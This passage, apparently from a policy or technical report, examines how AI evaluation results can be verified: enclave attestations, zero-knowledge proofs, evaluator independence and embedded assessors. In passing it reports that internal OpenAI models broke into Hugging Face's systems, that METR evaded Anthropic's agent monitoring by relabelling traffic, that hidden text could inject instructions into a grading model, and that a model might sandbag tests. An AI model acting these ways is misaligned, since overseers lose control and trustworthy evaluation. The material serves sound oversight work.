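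| Running the audit | The encrypted model, plus the auditor's encrypted test code and questions | Runs the test and calculates one overall result | The hash of the model, the hash of the test code and questions, and the result |
| Answering users | The model, the earlier attestations and a user's encrypted prompt | Stops if the model's hash doesn't match, otherwise answers | The model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result |

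The attestations from the preparation and the audit go into a transparency log. In the last stage, the user receives an attestation with each answer. If the hospital received these attestations with Heron 2's answers, it would know that the answers came from the audited model. Neither Alder nor the developer could prove this to the hospital before. The hospital could also take a harmful answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

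The preparation stage is needed because some enclaves are too small for the full model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and use this attestation to convince others that the audit of the smaller, quantised version is a valid approximation of auditing the full one. That seems too generous, because the two versions may behave differently. The hospital should ask for the version that was audited.

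The published design also has a small gap. According to the text, the audit's attestation binds the model and the test to the result, but the pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the test to the signing step and publishes the result separately. Anyone who builds the system should make sure the chip signs the result too. Otherwise, someone could attach a different score to a valid attestation.

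Ordinary signatures don't prevent a developer from running the test three times and reporting only the lowest score. This design could help because each enclave publishes an attestation when it starts, before it receives the model. If the enclave's program also required a receipt from the log before continuing, the log would record every abandoned run. The record wouldn't show which model the developer had meant to load, but Alder could ask why the log contained three starts and one result.

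#### What the prototype achieved

The Cambridge team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves that ran a 4-bit quantised version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The team ran 500 prompts each from MMLU, XSum (which asks for summaries) and ToxicChat (which tests whether a model produces toxic replies). They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor that had the same number of cores, and with a GPU running the model at 16 bits.

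| | Enclave, 4-bit | Ordinary processor, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself barely reduced accuracy, since the 4-bit model scored about the same without it. The 7.5-point loss compared with the GPU comes mainly from the lower precision and a difference in context window size.

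Schnabl and colleagues say in their introduction and conclusion that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU. At their own prices, it costs about 48 times as much ($5.80 divided by $0.12). The 21.7 figure instead divides the cost of the ordinary processor without the enclave, $2.61, by the GPU's $0.12.

For an evaluation, the speed may matter more than the price. At 1.84 tokens a second, a model needs about 36 minutes to write 4,000 tokens, while the GPU needs 20 seconds. The invented hacking test allows ten minutes per task, so a model in this enclave would run out of time after about 1,100 tokens. It would probably solve fewer tasks, so its score would understate how dangerous it is, even though the attestation was valid. Test designers who use slow hardware can avoid this by limiting tokens instead of minutes.

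Most of this slowness came from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites a much smaller overhead for NVIDIA's version, under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (its learned numbers) and almost none for one with 70 billion. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described GPU enclaves as limited to a single GPU, which restricted model size. The Blackwell system described in August encrypts traffic between GPUs, so larger models should now fit.

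The Google DeepMind pilot of August 2026 is probably the closest that real evaluators have come to such an audit. It kept the evaluators' questions secret but, unlike the Cambridge design, didn't give customers attestations linking the answers they received to the tested model.

### Who decides which code is approved

Bicakci applies enclaves to a different kind of evaluation, in which a public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. But a rejected applicant should be able to have an independent auditor check that the agency used the model and rules it had declared.

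For each proposal, the enclave would sign what Bicakci calls an attested evaluation bundle. The bundle contains hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full input to the model and the output. It also contains the output itself, a timestamp and the attestation of the model and rules. The agency cleans the text because an applicant might hide instructions to the model in it, such as a request for full marks in white letters on a white page. An auditor can use the hashes of the original file and the cleaned-up text to check that the agency submitted the right file and cleaned it as its policy requires.

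The same trick could affect tests in which one AI model grades another's answers, because the tested model could write something that influences the grader. A bundle for such a test should therefore include the exact text the grader received.

Bicakci presents a design and no experimental results, but the paper raises a question that applies to every enclave audit, which is who should maintain the list of approved hashes. An auditor has to compare the chip's measurement with this list, and if the agency maintains it, the agency can approve whatever it likes. Bicakci would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a group of several organisations to maintain it. For Heron 2, Alder could maintain the list, but a second organisation should do so if Alder also wrote the test.

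### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

An enclave's evidence depends on a manufacturer's hardware. A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematics and on the software that checks it. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) presented early protocols for proving a model's accuracy and for auditing models. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, developed a more general system for proving evaluation results. (A zkSNARK is a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof that needs no conversation between the two sides.)

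The developer first converts the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic steps, and publishes a hash of its weights. It then runs the test as usual. For each question x and answer y, it produces a proof of this statement:

```
"I know weights W whose published hash is H(W),
 and the model with weights W, given x, produces y."
```

The weights stay secret, although the proof reveals the general type of model. The developer can publish all the answers and proofs, so that anyone can calculate the score and look for problems the test wasn't designed to find, such as lower accuracy for one group of people. But a competitor could use the answers to train an imitation. The developer can instead produce one more proof that checks all the others and reveals only the final score. Customers then can't examine the answers themselves and have to rely on whoever audited the scoring program.

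The developer sees the questions in either case, because it runs the model and makes the proofs. An enclave can hide the questions from the developer, so it is better suited to tests that evaluators want to reuse.

In 2024 these proofs were far too slow for useful language models. South and colleagues took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to make one proof for nanoGPT, a tiny model with 250,000 parameters. The key for making the proofs was 219 GB. Since each new token needed its own proof, an answer of 4,000 tokens would have taken about 129 days, though many computers could have shared the work. Checking one proof took less than three seconds.

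#### Proofs for full-sized models

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) made proofs practical for small language models, and by November 2026 two new systems could handle much larger ones. Anthropic built one of them, FlashProve, with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other and compares it with earlier work.

| System | Model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
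|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per run | Yes |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds without a GPU | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 59 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

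These times were measured on different hardware and cover different amounts of text. Proving without a GPU can be slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a system called DeepProve took about 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 with only 16 tokens of text.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. That speed applies when it handles many requests together. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, points out that a single request takes much longer, at 59 seconds. Each FlashProve proof is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check.

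Most of those 110 tokens belong to the prompt. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof normally checks only the token the model rates most likely to come next. This suits a multiple-choice test, where each answer is a single letter. If each of 500 questions filled the 1,024-token limit, one GPU could prove all the answers in about 78 minutes, and checking them one at a time would take a little over two hours.

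Hacking tasks need long answers. FlashProve can optionally check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than whether each token was the most likely one. A truncated reply also passes this check. This is a serious weakness when a developer wants a low score, because the developer could cut off successful answers before the last step. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the stopping rule and any random choices. Solberg has an interest in the comparison, but also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs, hidden weights and a computer-checked protocol.

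If Heron 2 were the size of Qwen2.5-32B, Sable could prove 100 answers of up to 4,096 tokens in about two and a half hours, for roughly $6.40. But Sable doesn't hide the model's weights completely. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Heron 2's developer would probably refuse to use it. Solberg recommends the current version for open-weight models and for auditors.

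#### The model in the proof and the model on sale

Both systems prove what an integer version of the model does. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary from run to run. A proof needs one exact answer, so the developer must first convert the model to integers.

The conversion changes the model. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same next token first as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a test text. For two newer Qwen models, scores on a knowledge test and a mathematics test stayed within 1.7 points of the originals' scores. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked a different token first at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. As with a quantised model, the proof is not reliable evidence about the original, so the developer should either sell the integer version or have someone test how much the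 two differ.

The proving software can also contain mistakes. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. The team also wrote a slow checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast checker on every test proof. The hospital could use the fast checker for routine checks and the slow one for anything it planned to take to court.

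### Proving one test or every answer

FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the same model, and 94 times under the heaviest load its makers tested. That much computation would be hard to justify for every question from a hospital, but it could be reasonable for a test that runs once. If the hacking test cost $50 to run, proving it would cost about $3,600, far less than even an audit at AVERI's lowest assurance level.

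For everyday use, South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer at once and supply a proof later. To save more money, customers could ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers. If a provider secretly sent 5% of the hospital's questions to a cheaper model, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For this to work, the provider has to keep a record of each answer. The hospital also can't undo a decision it has already based on a false answer.

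AI developers have their own reasons to want proofs for everyday answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions attackers who alter a model's replies on their way to the user, and routing services that substitute a different model to save money. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which model version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. Such proofs may arrive sooner than proofs of whole evaluations, since developers would benefit from them even without evaluators.

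A third option is to repeat the calculation exactly. Rounding usually makes an evaluator's re-run differ slightly from the original, which gives a dishonest developer some room to hide changes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that these rounding differences are predictable and that software can reproduce them by simulating the GPU. An evaluator could then treat any mismatch as a sign of different software, a different model or a false log, instead of allowing for small differences. This is much simpler than a zero-knowledge proof, but the evaluator needs the model's weights on a machine it trusts. Developers of closed models might agree to that only if the machine were an enclave.

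### Attacks and blind spots

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made it. The Cambridge prototype uses enclaves made by Amazon, which also develops AI models. If Amazon had one of its own models tested this way, the attestation would come from its own hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that customers can choose which attestation to believe. However, this puts the model and the questions in several enclaves, and an attacker needs to break only one to steal them.

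Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that deduce secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, attacks that send the processor malicious interrupts, and BadRAM, which makes two memory addresses point to the same location. Some of these attacks are easier with physical access to the machine, so an evaluator should prefer an enclave hosted outside the developer's own data centre. When researchers discover a flaw, customers can stop accepting measurements from the affected software. They also have to decide whether to believe older scores, since an attacker may have known about the flaw before anyone published it.

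Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms in that study as adequate when the organisation running the model has the resources of a state. A hospital can probably accept this risk, but two governments checking each other's models could not. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

Tests of agents raise a different problem, because an agent may browse the web, run programs or attack a practice server. An enclave can attest to what happened inside it, but not to whether a reply from outside was genuine. A developer that wanted a low hacking score could make the practice server return errors, and the attestation would still correctly record that the model failed. For some tests, the evaluator could run the practice server inside the enclave too. For others, it could record all outside replies in the bundle,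 so that readers can at least see what the model received.

Zero-knowledge proofs are similarly hard to use with agents. HumanEval, for example, tests a model by having it write computer programs. South and colleagues note that proving the score while hiding the programs would also require proving that each program ran correctly. Proving this is much harder than proving what the model wrote.

A flawed test can also produce a valid proof. South and colleagues write that an attestation of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If an enclave had run the original hacking test on Heron 2, the proven result would still have included the 14 unfinished answers and the scoring mistake on task 58. A model that had learned to do badly on purpose when it recognised a test would also have received a valid certificate.

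### What the evaluator's signature adds

A chip can attest that a program with a certain measurement ran, but someone has to establish that this program gives a fair test. Alder could read the source code, check that the scoring rules were sensible and build the program itself. It would sign the approved measurement before the run, so that the developer couldn't switch to an easier version later. After the run, it might sign a statement like this one about the whole bundle, including the chip's attestation:

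> We read the test program, built it ourselves and obtained the measurement c81d…, which matches the enclave's. We wrote 40 of the 100 tasks and did not show them to the developer. The log contains an earlier run that started but has no recorded result. The developer attributes this to a memory fault, which we could not confirm. In 14 tasks, the model's answer was cut off at the output limit, so the score may be too low.

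Only the match between the two measurements comes directly from the machine's evidence. The rest depends on Alder's work and honesty, and customers know to blame Alder if it proves false. Alder can also withdraw its approval if someone finds a fault in the test, but the chip's attestation will still pass every check.

With this evidence, Alder would not have needed to rerun 30 tasks to check whether the developer had invented the results. It could have used part of its twelve days to try the 14 unfinished tasks with a higher output limit, and might have learned in July what it learned in October.

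## Independence, access and payment of evaluators

Even when a chip attests to the test run, much of Alder's statement about Heron 2 depends on Alder's honesty. The hospital can check that someone signed the statement with Alder's key, but the check would also pass if Alder had signed under pressure. Suppose the developer provides half of Alder's income and mentions, a week before Alder signs, that it hasn't yet chosen an evaluator for its next model. Alder might drop its sentence disputing the claim that Heron 2 "cannot meaningfully assist attackers", and its signature on the shorter statement would still be valid.

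### How a developer can put pressure on an evaluator

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers hold the data, logs and models that an evaluation needs. Developers can therefore largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Outside evaluators typically work either by invitation or for a fee. A fee creates a conflict of interest, but an invited evaluator may have to accept limits on what it reports. It also depends on developers' goodwill, because an organisation that studies unreleased models has little to do if developers withdraw access.

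The developer usually sets the timetable too. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even an honest evaluator can miss a great deal when rushed. Alder had twelve days and didn't get to the 14 unfinished tasks until October.

A developer that dislikes one evaluator's findings can also go to another. Suppose Heron 2 has a flaw that each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing, and the developer privately hires four evaluators who err independently. The chance that at least one of them misses the flaw is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The developer can then publish that evaluator's statement and withhold the other three.

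Evaluators could make this harder by logging each engagement before they start work. But a developer could look for evaluators willing to work in secret, so the hospital would have to reject signatures from organisations that don't log all their engagements.

### The AEF-1 standard and the letter's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to define when an evaluator can call itself independent. Its 2025 standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their results.

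One condition is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also clearly disclose conflicts of interest, and the checklist includes a question about whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. Finally, the evaluator must have had enough technical access to assess the characteristics it was evaluating.

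SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI models, follows AEF-1. Under its principles, developers may not redact results to hide unfavourable findings. When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test tasks private.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September 2026 concerns embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. It sets out five minimum conditions:

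1. **Independence.** AI developers don't own or govern the evaluator, and it does no other significant business with them. It keeps full editorial control, discloses conflicts and takes no payment that depends on its findings.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the developer's board. The developer may redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
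4. **Protection from retaliation.** Developers don't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and evaluators have funding they can count on even after such conclusions.
5. **Access.** Evaluators can see and use what the developer's own senior risk assessors can, and can talk to staff in private.

The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of how to standardise such conditions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks AEF-1 is too weak for this. The checklist covers simultaneous employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

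One evaluator in METR's November study of Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but "No" was still the correct checklist answer for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required. A coauthor of a report that evaluated GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor on that model's system card.

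Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 rules out control by the developer under review but not by a competitor. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't forbid the arrangement. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The letter's first condition is stricter because it rules out ownership by any frontier developer, although a small stake might not count as ownership.

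*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the Forum's own members, arguing that many of them depend on money from the effective altruism movement and recruit from the companies they assess. Some of this may be unavoidable, because many of the people who know how to test these models learned at an AI company. These ties are still a good reason to disclose more than AEF-1 requires.

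A co-signed statement could include a field for the terms of the work. For Alder, it might read:

> The developer chose us and paid us $400,000, half in advance and half on delivery, regardless of our findings. This was 30% of our income for the year. We asked for twenty days and received twelve. The developer could remove confidential details but could not stop publication. One of our four reviewers worked for the developer until 2024.

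The developer should also sign this text, because it knows whether the facts are right and has little reason to argue about the wording. The signatures wouldn't rule out a threat made over the phone, but the hospital would know that Alder had a lot to lose and could look for an evaluator that didn't.

### Levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to replace vague phrases such as "external testing". The access levels describe what a developer lets an evaluator see and do, whereas AVERI's assurance levels describe how confident an assessor can be in a conclusion.

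| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: sending questions and reading answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to each possible next token | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
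| AL3 | White-box: full access to the internal workings, and permission to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

The proposal treats time as a separate part, ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days. An evaluator should probably report each part separately. Alder had only black-box access to Heron 2 but received every transcript and the scoring code for the hacking test, so a single label would hide either the weakness or the strength of its access.

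Developers have some good reasons to limit access. An evaluator can work out details of a model's design from token probabilities, and an evaluator that works for several developers may carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with measures other industries use, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms.

How long access lasts also affects independence. An evaluator with a three-year agreement can publish an unwelcome report in the first year without losing access for the next two. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says independence depends partly on who controls the computing power, data, funding and models, and recommends written access terms that last several years. It applies this test to Kenya's part in a joint exercise on AI agents, but the public record doesn't show how long access lasted or whether Kenya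 could renew it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first embedded evaluation, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that some of this monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's traffic a different label, and the monitoring then missed it. An evaluator who could only send questions to a model would have had little chance of finding this.

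The second case was an investigation at OpenAI in July and August, after internal models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI agreed to further visits when early drafts of the report had gaps, for a total of six days. The investigators still couldn't question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

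In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to permanently hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-like access too. On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

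Under the accord, a company monitors its risks, sets up internal controls and brings in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether they work. Internal teams deal with any problems found, and an independent board committee oversees the findings and the response. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical and summarized part of the deal as "police yourselves".

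Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions.

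Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

The Accenture partnership is by far the largest of these financially. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

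Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and Anthropic regards this experience as useful for evaluation. But if much of that work involves Anthropic's models, it may conflict with the letter's first condition, which rules out other significant business between the two companies. A hospital that sees Accenture's signature on an evaluation of Claude should ask how much Accenture earns from its other work involving Claude.

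OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but argues that they give less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Embedding evaluators in a company gives them better evidence but may make them less independent, since they spend months alongside the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings from time to time. They also recommend publishing detailed reports at least every quarter, with only sensitive information redacted, and escalating serious concerns directly to the board if they remain unresolved.

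### Objections to the accord and to Anthropic's approach

In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, Desai (2026) objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks.

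Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and the article discloses this. Stricter rules about qualifications would probably bring such firms more business. Even so, people with different interests have made much the same complaint. Kalkar and colleagues write that standards and accreditation for evaluators are still at an early stage, and that this leaves the field open to capture by industry. (Some of them work for evaluation organisations as well.)

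*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026), an article for the law and policy site Just Security, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic had already acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. It also said that embedded evaluators make its own accountability easier to verify without reducing it.

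The best evidence so far is METR's November study, in which METR used its right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. But most of the study's best evidence stayed hidden, so the answer to Aswad's question is probably that there is some oversight for readers who trust METR.

### What laws require, and who else could pay

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers who sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with some exceptions. It also says evaluators should have "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues believe these three standards correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

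The Code does not specify what makes an evaluator qualified or independent. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on this question, planned for July. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the discussion.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Illinois goes further, with a law that requires annual audits from 2028.

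Some newer laws concern the evaluators themselves. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets organisations earn an official designation by showing their expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to hire a designated organisation. Another Californian law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, and Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five approved organisations. These registers could be useful for co-signing if they also listed each organisation's public key or signing account. The hospital's software could then check automatically that a signature came from a designated evaluator.

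Licensing evaluators doesn't change who pays them. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the payer from the evaluator, and discuss how a fund could collect money, select qualified organisations and pay them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* uses Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as its model and argues for building such institutions before the first disaster.

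If Heron 2's developer had to pay into a fund of this kind, and the fund assigned Alder to the review, the developer couldn't replace Alder or threaten its next contract. The developer could still delay access or withhold transcripts unless a law or contract forbade it. The fund's managers would gain much of the power the developer lost, so their independence would matter a great deal.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

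An evaluator can be free to publish and still have little effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 findings about frontier models and classed 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

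Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly connected to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those led to binding action.

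Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings counted as having no response, because a company that fixed a problem quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would be included in that figure. The study shows how rarely an outsider can tell whether a finding changed anything, which is a serious problem for the hospital. If Alder reports that Heron 2's filters let hacking requests through and the developer says nothing, the hospital has to assume that the weakness is still there.

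Co-signing could help somewhat by giving the developer an obvious place to reply. The developer could sign a statement that identifies Alder's finding by its hash and describes the change made, its date and the model version. Alder could then test the change and sign the result. A developer could still refuse to answer, but a customer's software could flag any finding left unanswered for 90 days.

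### How much a second co-signer adds

The hospital might try to make up for one evaluator's weaknesses by requiring a second evaluator's signature. Suppose each would miss a certain flaw 30% of the time. If they err independently, both will miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that both use the same test harness, and that in 20% of cases the harness hides the flaw from anyone who uses it. In the other 80% of cases they err independently. If each evaluator still misses the flaw 30% of the time overall, it must miss it 12.5% of the time when the harness works properly:

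```
one evaluator misses it:  0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125    = 30%
both miss it:             0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125²   ≈ 21%
three all miss it:        0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³   ≈ 20%
```

The second signature therefore reduces the risk from 30% to 21% instead of to 9%, and adding more evaluators with the same harness cannot bring it below 20%. The hospital would do better with a less skilled second evaluator that built its own harness. Even if that evaluator missed the flaw half the time, both would miss it in only 15% of cases (0.3 × 0.5), as long as their errors were independent.

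Shared settings can have the same effect. If ten organisations had rerun Heron 2's hacking test with the 4,000-token limit, all of them would probably have reported a score close to 12. Evaluators who share a funder, a deadline or former colleagues may also hesitate over the same findings. The hospital can account for this only if each co-signer lists its harness, settings, main funders and recent ties to the developer in its statement.

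## What a valid co-signature establishes, compared with a software attestation

The hospital's software can check both signatures on the Heron 2 bundle almost instantly, but how much the hospital can then believe depends on what the signers claim. The table below compares a co-signed evaluation such as Alder's with a typical software attestation, in which a build service signs a record of how it made a program. It assumes all signatures are valid.

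| Claim | Software attestation | Co-signed evaluation | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the file | Established from the moment of signing | Established for every file in the bundle, from the moment of signing | For anything earlier, server records or a re-run |
| The named party signed | Someone with its key or account did | The same, for each of the two parties | Signs that nobody stole the key or account, and that the signer had permission |
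| It signed at the stated time | Established by a trusted timestamp | Established for the signature, but not for the test | A test plan logged before the run, or server records |
| This is the right artefact | The user can compare hashes | The same for a downloaded model, unknown for a hosted one | A signed link from the name to the files, plus behavioural tests or an enclave's attestation |
| The signer followed the stated procedure | Recorded as far as the build service could observe it | Supported for the steps the evaluator watched or repeated | Complete logs, an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof |
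| Others would get the same result | Established if independent builders got the same hash | Supported within a margin, for the part the evaluator reran | A full re-run by someone else |
| The conclusion is sound | Not covered | At most, the evaluator's opinion | A review of the test's design, and new tests |
| It is safe to deploy | Not covered | Not covered | Tests in the customer's own setup, a review of the safeguards and the company, and a decision about how much risk is acceptable |

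For the first three claims, a co-signed evaluation is about as good as a software attestation, because the same tools support both. For the remaining claims, the software attestation is stronger, mainly because people can hold a program's files and, in some projects, reproduce them exactly.

### Reproducible builds

Most people install a program as a binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler makes from source code. Even if the source code is public and harmless, whoever compiles it could add harmful code, and a signature on the binary wouldn't reveal this. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code can recreate the same files bit for bit. If several unconnected people compile the program and get the same hash, an attacker would have had to tamper with all their builds in the same way.

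Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running the Bitcoin network, goes through this with each release. The instructions in Bitcoin Core's repository of build attestations and in Bitcoin Core's *Verify Binaries* describe roughly these steps:

1. Each builder compiles the new version from source with Guix, a tool that gives everyone the same compiler and libraries.
2. Each builder lists the hashes of the resulting files, signs the list and adds it to the public repository.
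3. The Windows and macOS versions also need code signatures. The project generates these from the finished files and sends them to the builders, who attach them and sign a second list of hashes.
4. A user decides which builders to trust and collects their public keys. A script then checks the signatures on the list and compares the hash of each downloaded file with it.

Users can also require a minimum number of trusted signatures, which one of the project's examples sets at ten. Anyone can contribute an attestation. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue Beneath the Binary Verifying Trust* reports that many regular signers have never written code for the project.

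In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that Debian, a free operating system, would now automatically keep new packages out of "testing", the collection from which its next stable version comes, if nobody could reproduce them. The same applies to packages already in testing that stop being reproducible. A follow-up message, *Re: bits from the release team*, lets maintainers request exceptions. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that Debian's rebuilding service was already reproducing more than 98% of the packages.

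Reproducing a build exactly takes a lot of work, because incidental details of the build process can change the hash. In *Reproducible Builds in Language Package Managers*, Nesbitt (2026) describes how the Go programming language team had to remove ten sources of variation from its tools, including file paths and the order in which the software processed certain lists. Andrew Ayer has since independently checked more than 2,672 builds of those tools, and all of them matched.

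### Where the parallel weakens

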